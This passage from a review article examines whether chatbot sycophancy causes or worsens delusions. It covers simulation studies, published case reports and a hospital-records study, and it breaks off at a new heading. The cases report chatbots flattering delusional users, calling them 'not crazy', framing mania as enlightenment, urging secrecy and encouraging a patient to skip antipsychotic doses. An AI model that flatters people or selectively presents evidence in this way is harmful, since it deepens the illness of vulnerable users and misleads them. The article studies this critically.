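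They also ran 300 simulated conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played a user whose team had not invited him to lunch, and another copy played the chatbot. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. When either speaker's message was more paranoid, the other's next message tended to be more paranoid too. This shows that the model tends to follow the tone of a conversation, but no human took part, so it can't show that people do the same.

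The comparison with *folie à deux* fails in several ways. The dominant partner usually brings the idea, and in this account that partner is the user. A deluded sister would defend her belief, whereas a chatbot often backs down when challenged, and the user can start again in a new chat. Nielsen and Osler add that Lasègue and Falret considered the first person insane and the second merely absurd, but a chatbot in the first role is not insane, and a user in the second may be seriously ill. In the newer *folie à deux* cases that recorded the length of exposure, the second person had been exposed for about six years on average, while Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to believe he was living in a simulation, changed within weeks.

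Isolation and trust in a single voice are still common to both situations, and simple arithmetic shows why they could matter so much.

### Ten agreements and three friends

In a hypothetical example, a man thinks there is a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99, that he has discovered a new law of physics. He describes the idea to a chatbot in ten different ways, and it agrees every time. He assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to agree if he is right as if he is wrong (a likelihood ratio of 2). If he also treats the answers as independent, each one doubles the odds. Ten doublings multiply the odds by 1,024, raising them to 1,024 to 99, or a probability of about 91%.

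His arithmetic is correct, but his assumptions about the chatbot are wrong. If it would have agreed whether or not he was right, the likelihood ratio is 1, and his confidence should stay at 1% however many times it agrees. If it would agree 90% of the time when he was right and 80% when he was wrong, ten independent agreements should raise his confidence only to about 3%. The answers are also not independent, because they come from the same program and, within one conversation, each depends on the earlier ones.

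Suppose he tells three friends and they all disagree. He thinks each friend is four times as likely to disagree if he is wrong as if he is right, which is a likelihood ratio of 1/4. The three disagreements together divide his odds by 64, leaving 16 to 99, or about 14%. Someone who reasoned the same way but had no friends to ask would stay at 91%, however careful their arithmetic.

Whom a user trusts matters as much as whether he has company. If the man has decided that his friends don't understand physics and gives each of them a ratio of only 1/2, he ends at about 56%. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study of general-knowledge questions in which people's beliefs shifted more when they considered the chatbot intelligent. Whether they thought it was conscious predicted the shift less well. If that holds for delusions, a user who sees the chatbot as a brilliant expert could be vulnerable even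 without feeling attached to it.

Real people don't calculate like this, and three friends may share the same prejudice. The example also applies only while the man can still change his mind. Once he dismisses everything his friends say, their words have a likelihood ratio of 1 and no longer affect his belief. Isolation and misplaced trust could therefore matter more than poor reasoning while a belief is growing, and less after it is fixed.

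*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) derives a more general result. It models a chatbot that chooses examples to fit the user's current guess, and a user who assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world. Each user tends to become more confident in their initial guess, but averaged over many such users, belief moves no closer to the truth.

They then asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule behind sets of three numbers, starting with 2-4-6. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Among participants who saw random examples of the rule, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those using an ordinary version of GPT-5.1. Of those whose chatbot had instructions to praise their thinking, 11.8% succeeded, so praise alone doesn't explain the poor results. The experiment shows that unrepresentative examples can mislead people who have no psychiatric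 illness, although getting a five-minute number puzzle wrong is very different from having a delusion.

### What if the user is suspicious?

The man in the example never wonders whether the chatbot would agree with anything he said. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of users who do. An ideal Bayesian updates every belief exactly as the laws of probability require.

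The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a true claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each round she voices an opinion, and the surer she is of it, the more often she voices it. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. In an impartial reply, it reports one of them at random. In a sycophantic reply, it supports whatever she has just said, even if it has to invent the evidence. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

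For a user who trusts the chatbot, each report changes the odds by a factor of 1.5, as much as one bead does in the jar test for jumping to conclusions. If she receives twelve more reports for the false claim than for the true one, her confidence in the false claim rises from 50% to 99%. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. When every reply was sycophantic, she received no information from the world, and the opinion she happened to voice first decided the outcome. A chatbot that invented evidence at random led users to 99% confidence in the false claim less often, so following the user's opinion did harm beyond that of false information.

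Chandra and colleagues tested two remedies:

| Remedy | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful chatbot | It could choose which evidence to report but could not invent any | Fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot, even at 10% sycophancy |
| Informed user | She knew how sycophantic replies worked and estimated how common they were | Far fewer spirals, but still more than with an impartial chatbot at 10% to 50% sycophancy |
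| Both together | A truthful chatbot and an informed user | Low rates, but above those for an impartial chatbot from 20% sycophancy upwards |

A truthful chatbot can still mislead users by choosing which facts to present. When the user voices the false claim and the chatbot has two true pieces of evidence to choose from, there is a 64% chance that at least one supports the claim, compared with 40% for a single piece picked at random. A truthful sycophant misled informed users more than one that invented evidence did, probably because selective truths are harder to notice. This risk rose with the share of sycophantic replies. When the chatbot could invent evidence, extreme sycophancy was less dangerous to informed users than moderate sycophancy, because constant agreement made the sycophancy easier to detect.

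The phrase "ideal Bayesians" makes the result sound stronger than it is. The uninformed user reasons perfectly from a false assumption, like the man with the law of physics. The informed user is a fairer test, and probability theory keeps her risk small. If she starts at 50% and correctly understands how a source might mislead her, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood at most about one time in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues respond that even a tiny increase would affect many people when a billion use chatbots. They also note that Torres kept spiralling after he came to suspect his chatbot of flattery, so awareness may protect real people less than it protects ideal Bayesians.

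The simulated user also talks to nobody else for 100 rounds, so every result assumes isolation. Unlike a person with a delusion, she would give up the false claim if enough evidence pointed the other way. The model offers a plausible explanation of how someone becomes very confident, but not of why the belief then resists correction.

### The argument from radio and television

The opposing view is that technology supplies the content of delusions without causing them. On this view, as in Kapur's theory, an illness creates a need for an explanation, and the person takes one from the surrounding culture. The psychologist Paul Meehl observed that nobody can have a delusion about Jesuits without having heard of them.

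*Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) collects two centuries of evidence on delusions about technology. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled their thoughts and movements. Slovenian psychiatric records from 1881 to 2000 contain more delusions of outside influence and control after radio and television arrived. In an American clinic between 2016 and 2024, 104 of 201 patients with delusions had delusions about technology, and the odds of having one rose by about 15% a year. Some patients had delusions about the internet although they had never used it, so a technology can become part of a delusion without having caused it.

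On this view, the chatbot's agreement matters little, because a person who finds confirmation in a newsreader's lapel pin could find it in almost any reply. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that contradicting a delusion often fails too, so an encouraging reply isn't by itself evidence that the person ended up worse off than they would have with a different reply.

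However, the historical evidence is weaker than it looks. Hospital records show what deluded patients believed but not how many people became deluded, so they can't establish that radio caused no delusions. Bokhari and colleagues admit that the argument risks being circular, because its supporters can count any new technological theme as confirmation. The argument is also mainly about where delusions come from, and chatbots could strengthen existing delusions even if they never start one.

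### What a responsive partner adds

A chatbot can explain away whatever doesn't fit a user's delusion, whereas someone who hears secret messages in radio broadcasts has to do all the interpreting, and the next broadcast may not fit. Augustin and colleagues distinguish delusions about a technology from delusions that a person builds through interaction with it. They suggest that chatbots make the second kind possible by combining sycophancy, imitation of the user's language and content tailored to the user. They cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o in which the chatbot adapted to the user's style almost immediately, while users gradually moved towards the chatbot's. This is some evidence that chatbots and users influence each other, but it concerns style and doesn't show that they come to share delusions.

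Nielsen and Osler think the effect may extend beyond particular beliefs. People normally get their sense of a common world from others, who see it from their own positions and sometimes object. A chatbot has no position of its own but can feel like someone who does. A user might therefore feel in touch with a shared reality while drifting into a private one. Nielsen and Osler call this "existential drift". The idea fits accounts of users who withdraw from family and friends, but it is hard to test because the drift, as they define it, need not involve delusion.

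Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* that vulnerability, heavy use and agreeable replies reinforce one another, but they accept that the illness may come first.

The most direct test would randomly assign people with emerging delusions to agreeable or more challenging chatbots, but deliberately reinforcing their delusions would be unethical. The next best evidence would be that a chatbot's replies help predict what the user believes next, even after accounting for what the user already believed. Mehta and colleagues found that a statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted real conversations better than one in which only the user influenced the chatbot. A hidden cause, such as worsening mania, could still produce some of that pattern.

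The two views also imply different patterns across whole populations. If chatbots supply only the content of delusions, more delusions should feature AI, but the number of people with delusions and how long the delusions last should stay the same. If agreement strengthens delusions, they should last longer or become firmer among users of more agreeable models than among similar users of less agreeable ones. A company that makes its chatbot less agreeable for everyone on the same day creates a rough natural experiment, provided researchers count cases the same way before and after.

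## Published case reports

A case report is a doctor's account of one patient, usually in a medical journal. It can show in detail what happened to that person and in what order, but it can't provide a before-and-after comparison across thousands of users. Doctors have published only a few case reports about chatbots and delusions, and larger totals need checking. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) lists 35 publications, including ethics papers and studies of therapy apps, but refers to them as 35 clinical cases. Only six are reports on one to three real patients.

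### A woman looking for her dead brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, is the most informative report. It describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no previous psychosis or mania. She had diagnoses of depression, generalised anxiety disorder and ADHD, and took venlafaxine (an antidepressant) and methylphenidate (a stimulant). She said she had long been prone to "magical thinking". She had also worked with language models and knew how they worked, so ignorance of the technology doesn't explain her case.

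One woman started using GPT-4o after an on-call shift that left her with a "36-hour sleep deficit". She used it partly for everyday tasks and partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. She stayed up another night using it, gave it details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". The chatbot replied that it could never replace him and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also listed traces of his life online and described "digital resurrection tools" for building an AI that sounded like him. As she became more convinced, it wrote that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something".

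Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated, talking fast and jumping from one idea to the next. She believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Doctors stopped the methylphenidate, gradually withdrew the venlafaxine and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared on the third, cariprazine, and she went home after seven days. The doctors recorded an unspecified psychosis and thought bipolar disorder was possible.

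The psychiatrists had the patient's chat logs, so they did not have to rely on her memory. She was already short of sleep when she first opened the chatbot, and the idea that her brother had left something behind was her own. The chatbot then encouraged the idea, and the full delusion followed. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped the delusion to form, which is a fair reading of the logs. But nobody can know whether she would still have become delusional after a second night without sleep if she had spent it looking through her brother's old emails instead.

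After she left hospital, her outpatient psychiatrist stopped the cariprazine and restarted the other two drugs. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, and used it for a kind of therapy and for long conversations about a man she liked. Three months later she lost sleep because of air travel and again became convinced she was in contact with her brother. This time she also believed ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. Doctors restarted the cariprazine, and she went home after three days without delusions.

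When doctors suspect that a drug has caused a side effect, they check whether the problem goes away when the patient stops taking it and returns when the patient starts again. Her delusions seem to fit this pattern with the chatbot, since they cleared in hospital and came back after she had resumed using it. But before the relapse she had also stopped her antipsychotic, restarted a stimulant and an antidepressant, and lost sleep again, any of which could have contributed.

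She had apparently used ChatGPT for some time without delusions before the disrupted nights. ChatGPT had also switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate", and Pierre and colleagues say that the second set of delusions arose largely without its encouragement. The relapse therefore probably did not require a chatbot's agreement, although that agreement may have mattered the first time. Kapur observed that psychotic symptoms in general tend to return with the same themes as before.

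The stimulant is a less likely cause than it first appears, because the large study of prescribed stimulants found extra risk with amphetamines but none with methylphenidate. Venlafaxine may have contributed, since antidepressants can trigger mania in some people. The evidence that sleep loss contributed is stronger. Insomnia is often an early symptom of psychosis, but here the sleep loss had outside causes both times, a work shift and a journey.

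Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who described this case, thinks heavy chatbot use may be a symptom. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that Sarma also thinks chatbots may trigger psychosis in people with no predisposition, or worsen it in people who have one. This woman had several risk factors, so her first episode best fits the last possibility.

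### Drugs, fever and mania

Drugs played a more obvious part in a British case. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties with no psychiatric history and no known family history of mental illness. He was stressed at work, had gambling debts and had lost a parent a few years earlier. At a recreational event he took about 10 grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms and 5 millilitres of a liquid preparation, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. Over six nights he slept about five hours in total. He also talked at length with GPT-4o to make sense of the experience, and came to believe that his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study its link with AI.

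In the transcript he gave Shah and Morrin, the chatbot sensibly advised him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But most of its replies flattered him. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it answered that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked what mania was, it replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was checking in and wanted care, so it treated his question as evidence that he was well.

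In the emergency department he refused olanzapine, an antipsychotic, partly because of the chatbot's advice. Doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. Over two weeks he began to sleep normally and his grandiose ideas faded. He later spent six weeks in a private hospital, where he was mildly manic at first and again refused olanzapine, but recovered anyway.

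Shah and Morrin think the drugs were more likely than the chatbot to have caused his symptoms. The symptoms began after he took the drugs, and his recovery doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause, because he stopped taking drugs, caught up on sleep and cut back on ChatGPT in the same period. The man called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He wrote that years of reliable answers at home and at work had taught him to trust AI, and that during the episode he ignored his family, friends and doctors. When he later gave the same prompt to a different language model, it suggested that he speak to a doctor or other health professional.

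*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) reports a similar mixture of causes in a 41-year-old man at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire. He had a history of psychosis brought on by cannabis and anabolic steroids. He was sleeping very little and working longer and longer hours with AI on what he called "quantum research". He also used AI to generate symbols, one of which reminded him of one from his childhood. After a disagreement with his parents, he went to a hotel, felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him because of his work, and called the police.

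Tests confirmed that the man had recently used cannabis and suggested that he was taking steroids. He declined admission and left the next day, so nobody could see whether he would recover without the drugs, the AI or both. Caldwell and Ho think his work with AI probably made him worse by reducing his sleep. They quote none of the AI's replies, so readers can't judge whether it agreed with him. The case shows only that a man with a known vulnerability incorporated AI into a persecutory delusion.

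Physical illness complicates the case of a 13-year-old girl described in *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026). Her parents took her to a British emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia and confusion that came and went. She had a fast heartbeat and a slight fever, heard the voices of ancestors and politicians, and believed that other people could hear her thoughts. Fever and fluctuating confusion can be signs of a physical illness that affects the brain, but extensive tests found no such illness. She probably had a virus, and she had been drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks.

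Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of treatment at home. About two months after she first went to hospital she became depressed, and her final diagnosis was bipolar disorder. That diagnosis fits her earlier anxiety and low mood and her family history of mood disorder.

The girl's parents found thousands of messages going back three months. The chatbot had assured her that a romantic interest returned her feelings and, when she asked about past lives, had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She was lonely, other children had bullied her, and she would stay up for five hours at night with what she called "a replacement friend". Those nights may have brought on a first manic episode, for which she was already at risk, or mania may have been developing already and kept her awake.

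### Advice against medication

Sometimes the chatbot becomes involved after the illness has begun. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that coded messages online were guiding him on a mission, and who avoided drinking water because he feared it would dissolve the messages. Six weeks after starting an antipsychotic, he had improved little and was now spending most evenings with a chatbot he called Noah. When he raised worries about the drug, the chatbot endorsed his belief that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

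Noah's doctors offered him long-acting injections so that he would not have to decide every day whether to take a pill, and he accepted. They did not argue about whether he was right. He also willingly deleted his chat history, switched off the chatbot's memory and joined an in-person support group. Over about three months, he became less sure of his delusions and more disappointed in the chatbot. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas call their account a "vignette" and a "scenario", so it is not clear how closely it follows one real patient.

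Harm from advice against medication is easier to trace than harm from flattery. The British man cited the chatbot when he refused olanzapine, and the 19-year-old's doctors could connect missed doses with poor progress. But people with psychosis often refuse treatment without encouragement, because they don't believe they are ill. These two cases are evidence that a chatbot can prolong an illness or make it more dangerous, but they are weaker evidence that it can start one.

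Chatbots can also do harm without agreeing with a belief. Abesadze and colleagues include the case of a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide because a chatbot gave him wrong information. He became paranoid and hallucinated. Bromide poisoning explains his psychosis, so his case, unlike others they include, is not evidence about sycophancy.

### Patients who took no drugs

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no history of psychiatric illness or drug misuse. Her mother had been depressed, but her family had no known history of psychosis. She was unhappy in her marriage, had a two-year-old with repeated infections, and was under pressure to return to a demanding job. About a year before she came to the clinic, she began to discuss her marriage with a chatbot, which at first improved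 her mood. Over several months, her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night, and she talked less to her husband.

The chatbot's replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from him that she began to suspect he was writing them. The suspicion became a fixed belief, and she also came to think that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them and that someone was watching her. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotics, proper sleep, psychotherapy and less chatbot use.

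Unlike most delusions reported in the press, this one did not need the chatbot's agreement. The chatbot's ordinary sympathy gave her enough material for it. However, Treuer and Incze include no chat log, and they chose the case to illustrate their theory that heavy chatbot use can resemble an addiction. They accept that the illness may have come first and led her to seek company from a chatbot.

A Danish master's student in his twenties had the fewest known risk factors of these patients. He had no personal or family history of mental illness, took no drugs, and had friends, a girlfriend and a close family. But both his parents had recently learned that they were seriously ill, another relative was dying, and he had a thesis to finish. Three months before he went to hospital, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary to ChatGPT and asked for a psychological assessment, and he felt that the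 chatbot knew him.

Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and that his ability to predict the stock market would protect Europe from American tariffs. The chatbot agreed with these ideas, linked them to events in the news and urged him to hide them from people who didn't understand him. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the Danish parliament and contacted several politicians before his family took him to hospital.

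His doctors eventually diagnosed mania with psychotic symptoms. He went home after five days and never took the antipsychotic they prescribed. He later admitted that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out. Three weeks after he left, the delusions had gone, and at seven months he was well and working full-time.

He and his psychiatrists believe that none of this would have happened without ChatGPT, and they may be right, but the evidence doesn't establish it. Many people have a first manic or psychotic episode in their twenties, often under stress, and seven months is too short to know whether he will have another one without a chatbot. On a trip eight weeks before he went to hospital, when he was already elated, his family noticed him sleeping less, but according to his smartwatch he generally slept about eight hours a night. Severe sleep loss is therefore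 an unlikely explanation for his illness.

### How reliable is "no history of mental illness"?

The best-documented case in the press is Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lives near Toronto. Fortune (2025) and a *New York Times* investigation based on his full transcript both describe him as having no history of mental illness. The investigation appears in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*.

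Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain the number pi after watching a video with his son. The chatbot praised his remarks about physics, and by midnight he was asking whether he sounded delusional. It replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". Soon he believed he had invented a form of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet, and he began warning government agencies. The conversation lasted 300 hours over 21 days, or about 14 hours a day. He asked more than 50 times whether his discovery was real, and each time the chatbot reassured him.

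Brooks's friendships did not protect him. His best friend of 20 years replied that he might be onto something, and other friends were drawn in too, but none of them could check the mathematics. Brooks gave up the belief after describing it to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was true near zero. But when the newspaper had a version of Gemini continue the original conversation from various points, its replies were about as encouraging as ChatGPT's. Gemini probably helped because Brooks started a new conversation and told the whole story in one message, not because it was a better chatbot.

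Brooks was described as having "no history of mental illness", but he had been through a bitter divorce and had closed his business. He used cannabis regularly and used more as the conversation became stressful, though he says decades of smoking had never affected his mind. He was also skipping meals and sleeping less. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, read hundreds of pages of the chat and saw signs in it of a manic episode with psychotic features. Brooks's therapist, who first saw him in July, over a month after the episode ended, thought he had not been psychotic or clinically delusional.

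It is also doubtful whether Brooks had a delusion in the strict sense, because he kept asking for checks and gave up the belief when he received a good one. His case may show how far a chatbot can mislead a person who can still change his mind.

The evidence of good health is thinner for Eugene Torres, the accountant who believed he was living in a simulation. The *New York Times* passage in Longreads (2025) rules out only illness "that might cause breaks with reality", which leaves room for other conditions, and it cites only Torres and his mother. His mother would probably know if he had been in a psychiatric hospital, but she might not know if he had once spent two weeks at university hardly sleeping and feeling like a genius.

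*The Observer* gives a much fuller history of Jim, a 51-year-old British sign-maker who became convinced that the chatbot Grok was alive. *AI Psychosis* (2026), the Pulitzer Center's republication of the investigation, reports that he had never had psychosis or mania before. But he had diagnoses of ADHD and post-traumatic stress disorder, had smoked cannabis from the age of 13, and had briefly been addicted to heroin in his twenties. He had been sober for more than ten years. During the episode he stopped sleeping and saw lines of computer code in front of his eyes. A shorter article could have truthfully said that he had no history of psychosis and left out his other diagnoses and past drug use.

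Pierre and colleagues suspect that many people in press cases had risk factors that a careful clinical history would have found, such as mild undiagnosed mood disorders, drug use, a family history of psychosis or a strong interest in the paranormal. The cases of the Danish student and the software developer are more convincing than Torres's because doctors examined them and asked about their families. Even doctors can miss a mild earlier episode that the patient never recognised as illness, and the 13-year-old's bipolar disorder became clearer only when she later became depressed.

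### Comparing the cases

In the table, "absent" means the person who described the case ruled the factor out, and "not reported" means they gave no information about it.

| Case | Earlier psychosis | Other mental illness | Sleep loss | Drugs and alcohol | Isolation | Bereavement or stress | Chatbot use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 26 (Pierre and colleagues) | Absent | Depression, anxiety, ADHD | Severe, before both episodes | Prescribed methylphenidate; others not reported | Not reported | Brother's death | Through the night |
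| Man, 30s (Shah and Morrin) | Absent | Absent | About 5 hours' sleep in six nights | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | Absent at first; later withdrew | Parent's death, debt, work | Prolonged; hours not reported |
| Girl, 13 (Aquilina) | Not reported | Anxiety, low mood | Total insomnia | Energy drinks; others not reported | Lonely, past bullying | School, romantic rejection | 5 hours a night |
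| Man, 41 (Caldwell and Ho) | Present, drug-related | Anxiety | Slept very little | Cannabis, steroids, growth hormone | Not reported | Disagreement with parents | Increasingly long working hours |
| Man, 19 (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas) | Already psychotic before heavy use | Social anxiety | Not reported | Not reported | Withdrawn | Not reported | Several hours a day |
| Woman, 30 (Treuer and Incze) | Absent | Absent | Long-term | Absent | Increasingly withdrawn | Marriage, sick child, work | Several hours a day |
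| Danish student, 20s | Absent | Absent | Mostly absent | Absent, apart from some alcohol | Absent | Illness in family, thesis | Intense for weeks; hours not reported |
| Allan Brooks, 47 | Absent; basis not given | Absent; basis not given | Late nights, early mornings | Cannabis, increasing | Absent | Divorce, closed business | About 14 hours a day |
| Jim, 51 | Absent | ADHD, post-traumatic stress disorder | Stopped sleeping | None for ten years; earlier cannabis, heroin | Absent | Not reported | Hours at a time |

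Everyone in the table used a chatbot heavily, which is unsurprising because heavy use is usually what leads a doctor or journalist to write about a case. It is more notable that seven of the nine people slept badly, and only the Danish student clearly did not. The 26-year-old woman's sleep loss came before her chatbot use. For most of the others, it may have been caused by talking to the chatbot at night, an early symptom of mania, or both.

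Isolation appears less consistently in these cases than theories of chatbot delusions would suggest. The girl, the developer and the 19-year-old were lonely or withdrawn, but four of the others had partners, friends or relatives around them when the episode began. The British man said he had people to ask but stopped listening to them, which suggests that trusting other people may matter more than having them around.

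Without a comparison group, these patterns can't show what raises the risk. If three-quarters of people who talk to chatbots for hours every night and stay well also sleep badly, then poor sleep in seven of nine cases is about what one would expect by chance. Reports of stress are hard to interpret for the same reason, since most adults could name a recent source of it. Abesadze and colleagues also list a report on three autistic users, one of whom became manic and psychotic and another of whom died by suicide. Because the report covers only autistic people, it can't show whether autism raises the risk.

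### Possibility, frequency and publication

If the software developer's history is accurate, this one case shows that people can become deluded during heavy chatbot use without an earlier psychotic illness. That is not very surprising, because no one who develops schizophrenia or bipolar disorder has a history of it before the first episode.

Case reports can also show how a chatbot might contribute to delusions. The transcripts contain replies that a doctor would regard as dangerous, such as ones that describe mania as an awakening or recommend secrecy. But case reports cannot show what would have happened without those replies.

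Case reports also cannot show how common the problem is, because they don't count the people without it. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, by contrast, identified 28 affected patients among 215,712.

The published cases also probably over-represent people without a psychiatric history. Journals favor novelty, and both Pierre and colleagues and Aquilina present their cases as among the first of their kind. A young professional's first psychotic episode is easier to publish than a slight worsening of suspicions in a man with long-standing schizophrenia. Newspapers have a similar reason to prefer people who seemed perfectly healthy. Patients who have recovered well are also more able to give consent and hand over their chat logs. The cases therefore can't show what share of all affected users have no psychiatric history.

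Other cases never come to light, because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots. The Danish student mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but nobody followed it up. About six months after leaving hospital, he saw a newspaper article about similar cases abroad and contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the chat log only after that. Jim's family encouraged him to use his laptop because it was the only thing that kept him still, and months passed before anyone treating him connected his illness with Grok.

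## Hospital records, user reports and company estimates

Unlike case reports, larger collections of data might show how common the problem is. Several now exist: searches of hospital records in Tennessee and Denmark, 185 accounts sent to a support group, estimates by two AI companies, and surveys of the public. Calculating a risk from any of these counts also requires the number of people among whom the cases arose. For example, 28 cases would mean a much higher risk among 100 chatbot users than among a million.

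### The Vanderbilt records

The hospital study that found 28 affected patients among 215,712 comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the notes of mental health patients from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for words related to AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, then read the notes and discarded irrelevant matches, which left 73 people.

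Bergson and colleagues sorted these 73 patients by what their notes described. In 28, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse, which the researchers call "AI psychosis". Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for example to look up recipes.

| | Chatbot use worsened psychosis (28 patients) | Delusions about AI, no recorded chatbot use (28) | Harmless chatbot use (17) |
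|---|---|---|---|
| Median age | 27.5 | 36.5 | 29 |
| Male | 68% | 50% | 88% |
| In a first psychotic episode | 61% | 29% | 18% |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 57% | 79% | 82% |
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 89% | 86% | 94% |
| Bipolar disorder with psychotic features | 25% | 11% | 18% |
| Schizophrenia | 25% | 18% | 47% |

Seventeen of the 28 affected patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among the other patients. The differences in earlier hospital stays, medication and suicide attempts were small enough to be due to chance.

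People in a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Of the 28 affected patients, 17 were in a first episode and 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the first-episode patients had that history. Some of them may have started the medication at that same visit, but otherwise most of the first-episode patients had already been treated for something else, such as depression or anxiety. Like the 26-year-old woman who looked for her dead brother, they had a history of mental illness but not of psychosis.

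Bergson and colleagues also sorted the cases by the four roles a chatbot can play. They rated the chatbot as an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 cases (64%), as the object of the delusion in six and as a catalyst in three. One case fitted none of the roles. By these ratings, the chatbot set off at most three of the 17 first episodes and worsened existing symptoms in at least seven.

The raters had doctors' notes but no transcripts, so they could have misclassified a patient who hadn't told doctors about early symptoms as a catalyst case. The split between catalyst and amplifier cases is therefore less certain than the percentages make it look.

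### Why early psychosis might raise the risk

Julia Sheffield, a co-author of the study, thinks people in early psychosis are vulnerable because they are so eager for answers. In the stage Kapur describes, before a delusion has formed, a person who consults a chatbot may still be deciding between explanations, such as tiredness or a secret message, and a flattering answer could influence that decision. Someone who settled on an explanation ten years ago has less need for the chatbot's opinion.

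Treatment could also account for the difference. People in a first episode have usually not started an antipsychotic, whereas many people with a long-standing illness take one. Those in a first episode are also less likely to have a psychiatrist, or relatives who have seen an episode before and know that sleepless nights and sudden insights can lead to another. If the lack of treatment explains the difference, patients with long-standing schizophrenia who stop their medication should be about as vulnerable as people in a first episode. They should be less vulnerable if the search for an explanation matters more, because they already have one.

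Sheffield told Psychiatric News that chatbot use might also lead people to isolate themselves. She suggests that doctors start by acknowledging what the patient is experiencing, so that the patient comes to rely on clinicians and family to make sense of it.

### How firm is the first-episode finding?

With only 28 affected patients, the true share in a first episode could plausibly be from about 42% to 76%. If just one of the 17 first-episode patients had had an earlier episode, the difference between this group and the patients with AI-themed delusions would no longer have been statistically significant at the usual level. The people who judged whether an episode was the first had also helped to sort the patients or rate the chatbot's role, and nobody has clinically validated the rating system.

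The way doctors take notes could explain part of the pattern. When someone arrives with psychosis for the first time, doctors ask at length about the previous few months. A patient who has had schizophrenia for fifteen years may get a short appointment about side effects, and the doctor may never hear about the chatbot. Harmless uses such as recipes are more likely to come up in small talk at regular appointments, which a new patient has not had yet. These differences would make first episodes look more common among the affected patients even if the risk were the same for everyone.

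Age is another possible explanation. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* points out that psychotic illness usually develops during the years of heaviest AI use. The affected patients were about nine years younger than those with AI-themed delusions, which could explain some of the gap between them. Age explains less of the gap with the harmless users, whose median age was 29 and of whom only three in 17 were in a first episode, though that group is very small. A better comparison would be with all of Vanderbilt's other patients with psychosis, but the study doesn't report what share of them were in a first episode.

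Doctors recorded 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, which later became known for sycophancy. The months after the release make up about 57% of the study period, so about 16 cases would have fallen in those months if the rate had been steady. More people were also using chatbots by then, and from the spring of 2025 doctors had read about the problem in the news. Either change could account for the extra eight cases. Doctors named ChatGPT in their notes in only 15 of the 28 cases, so some patients may never have used an OpenAI model. Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that their study design can't show that GPT-4o caused the rise.

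The study also covers only one of the three meanings of "vulnerable". Every patient had a psychotic disorder, so the study can suggest whose psychosis a chatbot is likely to worsen, but it can't show which healthy people will develop a delusion. It would not have included Allan Brooks, whose therapist thought he had not been psychotic.

### The Danish records

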